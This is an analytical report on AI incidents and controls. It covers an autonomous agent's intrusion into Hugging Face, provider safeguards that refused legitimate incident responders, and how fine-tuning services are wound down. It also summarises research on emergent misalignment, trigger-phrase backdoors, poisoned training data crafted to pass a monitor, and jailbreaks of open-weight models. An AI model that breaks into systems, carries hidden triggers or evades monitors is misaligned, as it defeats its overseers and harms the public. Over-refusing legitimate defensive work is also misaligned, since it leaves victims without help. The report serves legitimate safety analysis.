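In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to reconstruct the attack by sending a log of more than 17,000 events to leading hosted models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

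The company did not yet know which model had attacked it. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported in August that it was one OpenAI was testing. No rule about customer accounts would have stopped the attack, because the attacker was not a customer.

Critics of strict safeguards quickly cited the case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, by then a former White House AI official, as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that defenders cannot have their tools refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. His business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. Hugging Face's own statement was milder and described the episode as "not an argument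 against safety measures on hosted models".

Sacks is right about this task. GLM-5.2 could read the log, so refusing to read it protected nobody and delayed the victim. His argument does not extend to work that only the strongest models can do. Refusals were a common complaint among defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which covered the August launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber, reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

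One reply is that Hugging Face could have enrolled in a trusted-access programme. OpenAI had been running one since early 2026, and such programmes now cover incident investigation. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused or mention any application, so it is unclear how much enrolment would have helped. It would have had to enrol before the intrusion, because the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and even Anthropic's present two-day target for lowest-tier applications would have used up most of that time.

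Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that approved members still run into some blocks. The log also contained stolen credentials, which Hugging Face was glad to keep on its own machines. Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so an enrolled company might have had to choose between using the model and keeping those credentials to itself.

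Hugging Face advises other companies to vet, before they need it, a capable model that they can run themselves. This is practical for a company with its own large computers. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), more than six times as many as Galactica. A small firm would have to rent the hardware or use a weaker model, so most small firms would find it easier to enroll in advance.

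## Closing a fine-tuning service

Bans and restricted tiers change who can use a hosted model, but fine-tuning creates a modified version for each customer that nobody else can use. A provider that closes its fine-tuning service has to decide whether to accept new orders and what to do about the existing versions.

### From uploaded examples to a private model

In the most common kind of fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples of good answers, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains. An insurer that wants letters in its house style prepares a file in which each line pairs a request, such as a complaint about a late payment, with the letter its best clerk would send. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The insurer uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts a training job. The base can also be a model that the insurer fine-tuned earlier, so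 one private model can be built on another.

OpenAI can reject a training file as unsafe before the job starts. According to its *Vision fine-tuning*, it also assesses the result for safety once training is complete. The French developer Mistral also checks the file first. According to its *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*, training then begins only when the customer gives a separate command, unless the customer has asked for an automatic start.

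Training takes minutes or hours. The sample job in OpenAI's guide, which made ten passes through a tiny file, took about 15 minutes. The customer then receives a model name beginning with "ft:" and uses it in requests to the ordinary API. OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the examples and keeps the last three.

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud service Foundry, uses a method called low-rank adaptation. The training leaves the base model's weights as they are and learns a small correction to them:

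W′ = W + BA.

Here W is one of the model's tables of weights, with *d* rows and *d* columns. B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d* columns. If *d* is 4,000 and *r* is 16, W contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain only 128,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. The provider therefore needs little space to store a separate correction for each customer, but it cannot run them without the base model, so withdrawing a base model completely also removes its fine-tuned versions. The provider can instead stop selling the base model but keep it loaded for customers with fine-tuned versions.

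### What to do with each part

Refusing new fine-tuning jobs is the gentlest step, because every finished model still answers requests. It hurts customers who were about to start and those who need to retrain, such as an insurer that has to rewrite its letters for a new regulation. A provider that exempts existing customers has to define who counts as one. Microsoft treats a subscription as an existing customer of a deprecated model only if that subscription has used the exact version before. A department with a new subscription would therefore not qualify, even if another department in the same company does.

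A provider can let jobs already under way finish, pause them or cancel them. If it lets them finish, new private models may appear for some hours after the closure. Cancelling them wastes training that customers may have paid for. Microsoft lets customers pause a job, which stops the training and the billing, and a provider that expects to reopen could pause every job in the same way. Jobs that have passed the file check but not started should be treated like new jobs, since stopping them wastes almost nothing.

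Finished models are the hardest part because customers' products depend on them. OpenAI launched its self-serve service in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. If a provider leaves these models running, a customer who has already trained a harmful one can keep using it. If the provider withdraws them all, the insurer's letters stop immediately, and the insurer cannot take its model elsewhere. It can use the base model with longer instructions, but this does not suit everyone. A customer who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters said in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, that prompts and reference documents did not give the characters a consistent personality.

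Because each fine-tuned model has its own name, the provider can also withdraw some and leave the rest. If it discovered that its screening had been faulty since March, it could withdraw every model trained since then. It would also have to withdraw their checkpoints and any later models that used an affected model as a base.

The training files are easier to deal with. OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them, according to the policy quoted in *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?* Keeping them lets customers resume quickly when the service reopens. During an investigation, the provider might want to stop suspect accounts from deleting their files, which are evidence of what they trained a model to do. Erasing everyone's files would destroy that evidence and achieve little, because most customers will have their own copy and could use it to train another provider's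 model.

Closing a service on cloud platforms needs a separate decision because they may offer it on their own schedules. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, invited newcomers to bring their training data to Microsoft and reuse their OpenAI code. The employee expected Microsoft to be the only company still fine-tuning those two models from April, although OpenAI continued for its active customers. Such an offer saves customers a lot of work in a commercial wind-down, but in an emergency they could use it to get round the closure unless both companies acted together.

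### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI's wind-down is a planned product change, so its timetable shows the order of the steps but not how fast a provider could act in an emergency.

In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, so careful prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. Some customers suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money or computing power. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, thought that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives.

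| Date | Days after the announcement | What OpenAI closes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | 0 | New jobs for organisations that have never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | 56 | New jobs for organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | 169 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 6 January 2027 | 244 | New jobs for everyone else |
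| 14 January 2027 | 252 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |

OpenAI had announced the October shutdowns in a separate notice on 22 April, and by November it had removed those models from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

The July step suits a planned closure better than an emergency. OpenAI had announced the 60-day rule in advance, so an idle customer or a fraudster could apparently have kept access by sending one request to an old fine-tuned model in June.

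Customers who stayed with OpenAI's fine-tuning service to the end will get little from its last months. According to a customer's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI allowed fine-tuning of only four base models after October: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Under OpenAI's 14 October notice, all four will shut down eight days after the last training jobs, so a model trained on the final day will run for little more than a week unless the customer can buy dedicated capacity. The statement in May that finished models would run until their base models retired had suggested a much longer period of use.

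OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four, but has said it will add no new models to the fine-tuning service during the wind-down. So the insurer can only write better instructions for GPT-6 Luna and test whether the letters are good enough. OpenAI's own tool for such tests, Evals, became read-only on 31 October and was due to shut on 30 November, five weeks before the last training jobs. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo instead.

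OpenAI made opposite choices about customers' finished models in two earlier closures. In August 2023 it announced that it would shut down its original fine-tuning interface on 4 January 2024, along with every model trained through it, so customers had to train again on newer base models. In 2024 it gave 60 days' notice that it would stop new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002, two older text models, but it kept the finished models available. Those ran for almost two more years, until the October 2026 shutdown.

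Customers in the *Deprecation notice* thread complained about losing models they had spent a long time adjusting. One said it would rather switch to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

Mistral would no longer be a good alternative for customers who lose a fine-tuning service elsewhere, because it now marks its own as deprecated and no longer actively supported. Microsoft, Google and Amazon still sell fine-tuning of closed models, though often of old or small ones.

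| Provider | Models that customers can fine-tune | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Existing customers only, until at least April 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | By approval |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and some older Gemini models | Available in mid-2026, with some models in preview |
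| Amazon Bedrock | Several Nova models, two Titan models, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Available in July 2026 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small and Large, Codestral, Ministral and others | Deprecated |

In February, Microsoft planned to stop running fine-tuned GPT-4o models at the end of March 2027, but by June it had moved the date to 1 October 2027. In May, the month OpenAI began its wind-down, Microsoft made fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available to approved customers. Microsoft (2026) describes this as reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

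Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives the procedure, and StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) lists the models that could be tuned in June. Gemini 3.5 Flash had come out the month before, so Google was offering fine-tuning on a much newer model than OpenAI was.

The models listed for fine-tuning in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* include one Claude model, from March 2024. The Llama models on the list are open-weight, so a customer who lost access to Bedrock could fine-tune them elsewhere. In December 2025 Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning for its small Nova 2 Lite model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) reports an average accuracy gain of 66 per cent over base models. Amazon has a commercial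 interest in reporting large gains, but a gain of that size is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that most customers no longer need fine-tuning.

Mistral gives no reason for dropping its service. In March 2026 it launched Forge, a platform for companies and governments that want to train their own models, and argued that fine-tuning through an API was no longer enough for serious business use, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. OpenAI, by contrast, had argued that customers needed less than fine-tuning.

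### Signs of an incomplete closure

After withdrawing its fine-tuned models, a provider can check that they are offline by sending a test request to every "ft:" name in its records, including checkpoints. A normal reply is the clearest sign that a model is still running. Once Microsoft has retired a model, every request to it returns the HTTP error "410 Gone".

Fine-tuned models can keep running after their base model is shut down, so testing the base model is not enough. In September 2024 OpenAI shut down two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but exempted the models that customers had fine-tuned from them. The customer's list in the forum thread gives 23 October 2026 as the end date for those models, more than two years after their base models stopped taking requests. Similarly, under Microsoft's June schedule, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models run for a year after the base model retires.

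The provider should also look for jobs that finished after the cut-off. OpenAI's job records include creation and finishing times, so late jobs are easy to find. If users can still call a late job's model by name, the closure missed it because the model did not exist when the provider drew up its list.

Microsoft's customers can copy a fine-tuned model to another region or subscription, and the copy keeps working after they delete the original. Microsoft still holds the weights of both, so it can stop both, but only if it searches for copies rather than relying on the original's name.

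Notices can also be ambiguous about what has stopped. OpenAI says it will disable fine-tuned models when their base model is "deprecated", which it defines as meaning that the model's retirement has been announced but the model still works. Read literally, that would have ended the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before the real date. A Google customer whose business runs on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to ask in a forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, whether they would stop when the base model did on 17 October. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* says that retirement dates there apply only to the cloud platform, and that models may remain available through the separate Gemini API.

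A provider that tests only its own service will miss fine-tuned models still running through a reseller. OpenAI's shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini was 23 October 2026, but under Microsoft's June schedule, Microsoft customers can run theirs until 16 October 2027.

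## What an emergency halt to fine-tuning would actually stop

A provider that knows how to close its fine-tuning service still has to judge whether closing it would help. Fine-tuning can cause harm when a customer deliberately trains a hosted model to give help that the provider forbids, or when an honest customer's training unintentionally produces a model that misbehaves.

### Deliberate and accidental harm

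Fine-tuning can weaken a hosted model's safeguards, even though the customer never holds its weights. If the provider refuses the job, a customer who wants weaker safeguards will look for another way to get them. A customer who weakens them by accident has no reason to look for another way, and may not notice the problem until the model is answering the public.

Betley and colleagues described the best-known form of accidental harm in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their term for broad misbehaviour after narrow training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, and about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o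 gave no such answers.

Models trained on sound code behaved normally, as did models trained on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Another model learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the phrase was present.

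Later work has reproduced the effect many times, though its size varies widely. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, used three new sets of training examples and got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from small models, compared with 6 per cent in earlier attempts. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even in a model with only half a billion weights. It also appeared when training learned only one low-rank correction of the smallest possible rank, *r* = 1. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found it in OLMo models.

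*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports much lower rates. Across six training runs on flawed code, 2 to 5 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The classroom version, which behaved normally in Betley and colleagues' tests, gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time. The margins of error are wide enough that the two versions may not differ, but a provider should not assume that stating a respectable purpose in a training file makes the resulting model safe.

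Customers are unlikely to see the problem coming, because experts failed to predict it in a survey registered before the results came out, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. The paper's partial explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for training to reach.

### Screening as an alternative

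Providers such as OpenAI and Mistral already check customers' training files. Screening lets through legitimate jobs, such as an insurer training a model on its house style, so a halt is worth considering only for the harmful jobs that screening misses. Suppose a service trains 10,000 models a week, of which 20 would be harmful, and its screen catches 90 per cent of those. A halt would stop the two that get through, but it would also block 9,980 legitimate jobs. If the screen broke and caught only 10 per cent, a halt would stop 18 harmful jobs. These figures are invented, but the benefit of a halt probably depends as much on how well the screen works as on the number of attackers.

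Screening works on crude cases. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the training examples gave openly bad advice, on careers for instance, and a standard classifier, WildGuard, marked every one as harmful.

Subtler data is harder to catch because the fault may not lie in any single example. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models gave unsafe, discriminatory and privacy-violating answers after training on examples that were all acceptable in their original context. It warns that checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

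Developers have trouble filtering training data even when they know which behaviour they want to remove. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal update from a Google DeepMind team, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined three unwanted traits that a Gemini model had picked up in fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Deleting examples that showed bad properties often worked surprisingly poorly. For date confusion and blackmail, the cause was largely the AI model that had written the example answers. Having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not. An insurer that uploads letters its clerks wrote should avoid this problem, but a customer who generates examples with another AI model might not.

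In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe instructing a Claude model at Anthropic to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage. It could practise against the monitor, which a customer of a fine-tuning service could not do, and it faced only one of the several defences that Anthropic uses. The small model may also have been easier to misalign than a large one. The experiment therefore proves that data of this kind exists, but it does not measure how often a real customer would get it past Anthropic's defences. It also gave Anthropic examples for testing and improving its monitors.

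In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found a gap in a different kind of check. When they trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on poisoned examples alone, 6.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they mixed the poisoned examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. They found the same effect in a small program that recognises handwritten digits, where adding correct examples raised the rate of a planted error from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

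A provider that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore conclude that the batch is harmless. The better check is to train on the customer's whole file and test the result. OpenAI already assesses finished models, but these assessments can miss misalignment. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the misalignment rate rose only in conversations that resembled the poisoned examples, not under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misbehaviour varied across test questions even without a hidden trigger, so a short test could miss it.

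Screening is still useful. It catches careless and unskilled customers, who are probably most of those a provider has to worry about, and it places little burden on everyone else. But passing the screen is weaker evidence that a file is harmless if the customer is a skilled attacker. When a provider has specific reason to think that harmful files are getting through, running the same screen again will not show whether they are.

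### What a halt reaches

A halt stops almost all new alterations of the provider's closed models, as long as any resellers that offer fine-tuning stop too. It protects only models that customers could already fine-tune, and the main services do not offer Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra for fine-tuning. The newest model that OpenAI's own service offers for fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025.

An emergency halt to fine-tuning would not stop people from misusing models through prompting, which is how Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Models that customers had already fine-tuned would also keep working unless the provider withdrew them. Under OpenAI's planned wind-down of fine-tuning, such models stay available until their base models retire.

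Providers could repair some models that customers have already altered, instead of withdrawing them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* tested whether further training on good data could undo the damage, using 144 combinations of harmful and corrective training on each of three open-weight models. Misalignment was low afterwards in most cases. A provider could do this for an honest customer's model, as long as the halt exempts the provider's own repair jobs. The method suits accidental misbehaviour better than behaviour hidden behind a trigger, because the provider might not know which trigger to test to confirm that the repair had worked.

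A halt also doesn't stop people from fine-tuning open-weight models on their own or rented machines, and providers of closed models can't prevent this. An honest customer who switches to open-weight models could still produce a misaligned model by accident, since emergent misalignment also appears in Llama and Qwen models.

Finally, a halt does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only ordinary access to the closed model's answers, perhaps through fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic reported in February. According to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but no proof has been published.

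### The open-weight objection

Critics can argue from these gaps that a halt is pointless, because it inconveniences honest customers while attackers switch to open-weight models, which anyone can alter to remove the safeguards. George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that open-weight models are getting almost as good as frontier models, and that frontier capability without guardrails is now available to anyone. He was talking about cyberattacks, which his company sells protection against.

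The objection holds only if open-weight models are good enough to replace closed ones. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the gap in cyber skills between GLM-5.2 and closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate. A Reuters report by Baptista and Chen gives Z.AI's own scores for GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives scores on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

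| What the test measures | Source | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks and simulated networks | AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (November 2025 and February 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills overall | Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| Finding software flaws | Baptista and Chen | GLM-5.3, 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% | None |
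| Turning flaws into working attacks | Baptista and Chen | GLM-5.3, 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | 24 points |
| General ability | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* | GLM-5.3, 60 | Claude Opus 5, 63; GPT-5.6 Sol, 61 | 1 to 3 points |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. It may not keep narrowing steadily. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI trained the model to find flaws, but the model also more than doubled its predecessor's score at exploiting them, which Z.AI had not intended. The scores in the table's last row date from August, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

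The gap is largest for the most dangerous skill, but even there the open-weight model is still dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026), a study for Anthropic, concluded that the model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. It wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and with its restrictions removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

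A success rate of 12 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one working exploit after *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.88ⁿ,

which is 72 per cent after 10 attempts and 92 per cent after 20. The real figure may be lower. If the model succeeded every time on a few easy flaws and never on the rest, repeating the hard ones would gain nothing.

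Anthropic sells a competing product and has long argued for controls on Chinese AI, but other testers broadly agree with it about the model's strength. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. Attackers had also noticed the earlier GLM-5.2. A security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its limits.

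These results support the objection for deliberate attackers. Someone who wants a model for hacking can get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with prompts alone, and has little reason to upload a training file to a company that keeps records. The closed models available for fine-tuning also compare less well with open models than the table suggests. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2's general ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The newest OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune is GPT-5, from August 2025, and they need Microsoft's approval to do it. An attacker may therefore get a stronger altered model by starting from open weights. A halt could also make attackers harder to watch, by moving them from a service where the company sees their training files to machines that nobody monitors.

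The objection fails in two cases. It does not apply to accidental harm, since the insurer does not want a misaligned letter-writer and will not look for one on a model hub. It would also fail if a provider opened fine-tuning on a model well ahead of the open-weight ones, because an altered version could then do things that no downloadable model could, and a halt would delay the spread of that ability by some months. Fasano and colleagues give an idea of how much a few months can matter. Between April and September 2026, when Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of them would have found flaws anyway with other tools, so not all of these findings can be credited to the delay.

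### When to halt fine-tuning

A halt suits an emergency in which the harm comes from new training jobs on a closed model and the provider can't tell the bad jobs from the good ones. Suppose a provider learns on Monday that an update last Thursday broke its check on training files, and that several customers' support assistants have begun giving the public dangerous advice. If the service finishes 300 jobs a day, about 1,200 models need checking, and each day adds 300 more. Halting new jobs keeps that number from growing while engineers repair the check. The provider can also withdraw the 1,200 models and restore each one that passes a retest. The faulty models run only on the provider's machines, so the withdrawal reaches all of them, and most of the affected customers would rather have a short outage than a dangerous assistant.

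If the provider instead halts fine-tuning because customers could remove the safeguards from a very capable model, it should set a date to review the decision. Barry's estimate implies that the best open-weight model could match that model's cyber skills in six or seven months. After that, attackers could get similar skills elsewhere, but the halt would still keep honest customers from using the service.

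Suppose a criminal group is running GLM-5.3 on its own computers to attack people whose browsers have known flaws. A government order to halt fine-tuning at every US provider would not stop the attacks, because the group doesn't use a provider and may not have altered the model. Urging people to update their browsers would do more good, since software makers have usually fixed a flaw by the time it is widely known.

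## When a developer takes back a released model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies on other people's machines, but it can withdraw whatever it offers itself, such as a website for trying the model, the download page, or the code that runs it. Meta closed the website for Galactica, its scientific model, soon after launching it in 2022, but deliberately left the weights online. Microsoft deleted the download pages for WizardLM-2 soon after its 2024 launch to try to withdraw the weights.

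### Galactica's three days

Meta introduced Galactica on 15 November 2022 with a public demo that worked in any browser. The company had trained the model on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised that it could summarise research, solve equations and write encyclopedia articles.

Scientists soon found that its answers were fluent but often false. Vice reported that the model attached real researchers' names to papers that do not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. He expected such text to slip into real scientific submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot it. Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it to explain concepts from their own fields and got the right buzzwords with the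 wrong details, such as a mixture of two related algorithms. They argued that a summary only an expert can check is of little use to anyone else.

Other critics complained about the demo's filter. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the filter blocked an article about naked mole rats but let through instructions for making a bomb. Some testers liked the model at first. Enric Domingo, an engineer quoted by Silicon Republic (2022), called it "a very interesting tool", then noticed that it gave sources only in its encyclopedia-style articles and suspected that many of those were wrong or missing.

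Meta took the demo down early on 17 November. Papers with Code, the team behind it, thanked users for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", but that the models remained available to researchers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that it was no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing Galactica, and asked, "Happy?"

A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave VentureBeat (2023) a calmer explanation. She said that people had judged Galactica, a research project, as a product that would write their papers for them, and that Meta closed the demo so that nobody would be misled. She accepted that the company had misjudged expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use. She also said that Galactica made things up less often than other models of the time because it was trained on scientific data.

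Anyone could still download the model, in five sizes from 125 million to 120 billion weights, although some coverage took the notice to mean that researchers now had to ask Meta for it. The withdrawal therefore raised the equipment and skill a user needed, since the demo had required only a browser. At two bytes per weight, the largest version needs about 240 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. The smallest needs a quarter of a gigabyte and would run on almost any laptop, but it is a much weaker model.

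Withdrawing the demo reduced some of the harms critics feared but not others. A student who might have taken the demo's confident nonsense for fact lost access and was unlikely to install the model at home. Someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk could still download the weights. The student's protection was also short-lived, because on 30 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also tended to invent facts. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

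The episode had more effect on Meta's next model. When Meta released Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. LeCun said this was because people had "[thrown] vitriol at our face" over Galactica. A week after the release, someone posted a link to Llama's weights on 4chan.

### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

Microsoft announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024, with weights on Hugging Face and code on GitHub, and deleted both within hours. The model came from Microsoft Research Asia, and its largest version was a further-trained copy of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model that Mistral had released the week before.

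Microsoft does not allow its staff to publish a model until its Deployment Safety Board has approved it, according to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tests whether a model will do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM team had skipped this step. It apologised after a Hugging Face user noticed that the weights had disappeared about 20 minutes earlier. The team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process, so it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. It was running the test and would release the model again as soon as possible. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the apology, which the team also posted on Twitter on 16 April.

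404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to the sites Microsoft had just deleted them from. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for software developers, had already put WizardLM-2 on its service as an experimental model. It left the model running after the deletion and invited developers to try it. OctoAI also noticed that the deletion had made the model more popular, as Reddit users clamoured for a model they presumed to be toxic.

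OctoAI then had Vijil, a company that evaluates AI systems, test the model for toxicity. Vijil sent 9,900 provocative prompts to each of three models and counted the acceptable replies. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an earlier Mistral model trained to follow instructions, served as a comparison. The table shows how many replies failed, calculated from the pass rates OctoAI published.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts sent | Failures, WizardLM-2 8x22B | Failures, Mixtral 8x22B (base model) | Failures, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
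|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 35 | 244 | 46 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 36 | 204 | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 26 | 202 | 32 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 0 | 132 | 10 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 6 | 70 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 7 | 63 | 5 |
| Threats | 1,000 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Text to continue | 2,850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,900 | 112 | 949 | 136 |

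WizardLM-2 failed OctoAI's toxicity test about an eighth as often as its base model. Deleting it therefore left people with free access to a base model that was much more likely to produce toxic text. OctoAI's published overall scores put WizardLM-2 well ahead of Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, by 98.33 to 92.93, but the second figure must be a mistake. The other overall scores are averages of the pass rates for the nine kinds of prompt, and the same calculation for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct gives 98.49, so the two models were about equally unlikely to produce toxic text.

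These results do not mean that WizardLM-2 would have passed Microsoft's review. Vijil looked for toxic language, while the Deployment Safety Board looks at harmful tasks more generally, and a model that avoids toxic language can still help with a crime. The adversarial attacks come closest to what a determined user would try, but there were only 50, and WizardLM-2 failed two. OctoAI also had a commercial reason to publish a reassuring result about a model on its own service.

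Microsoft appears never to have released WizardLM-2 again. About three months after the apology, the researchers were publicising a paper on how they had generated the model's training data. A later copy of the WizardLM Team's Hugging Face page, probably from late 2024, lists ten older models but not WizardLM-2.

The team reportedly made the older models private at the same time as the retracted one, although nobody had complained about them. Together they had been downloaded more than 100,000 times a month, and demos that loaded them stopped working.

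Software breaks in this way because programmers usually write a model's name straight into their code. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied 5,139 changes to projects on GitHub in which programmers moved off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 94 per cent of the applications the name was fixed in the code, and an estimated 82 per cent of the moves came after the shutdown, when the application was already failing. Those providers had given between two weeks' and a year's notice, whereas the WizardLM team gave none.

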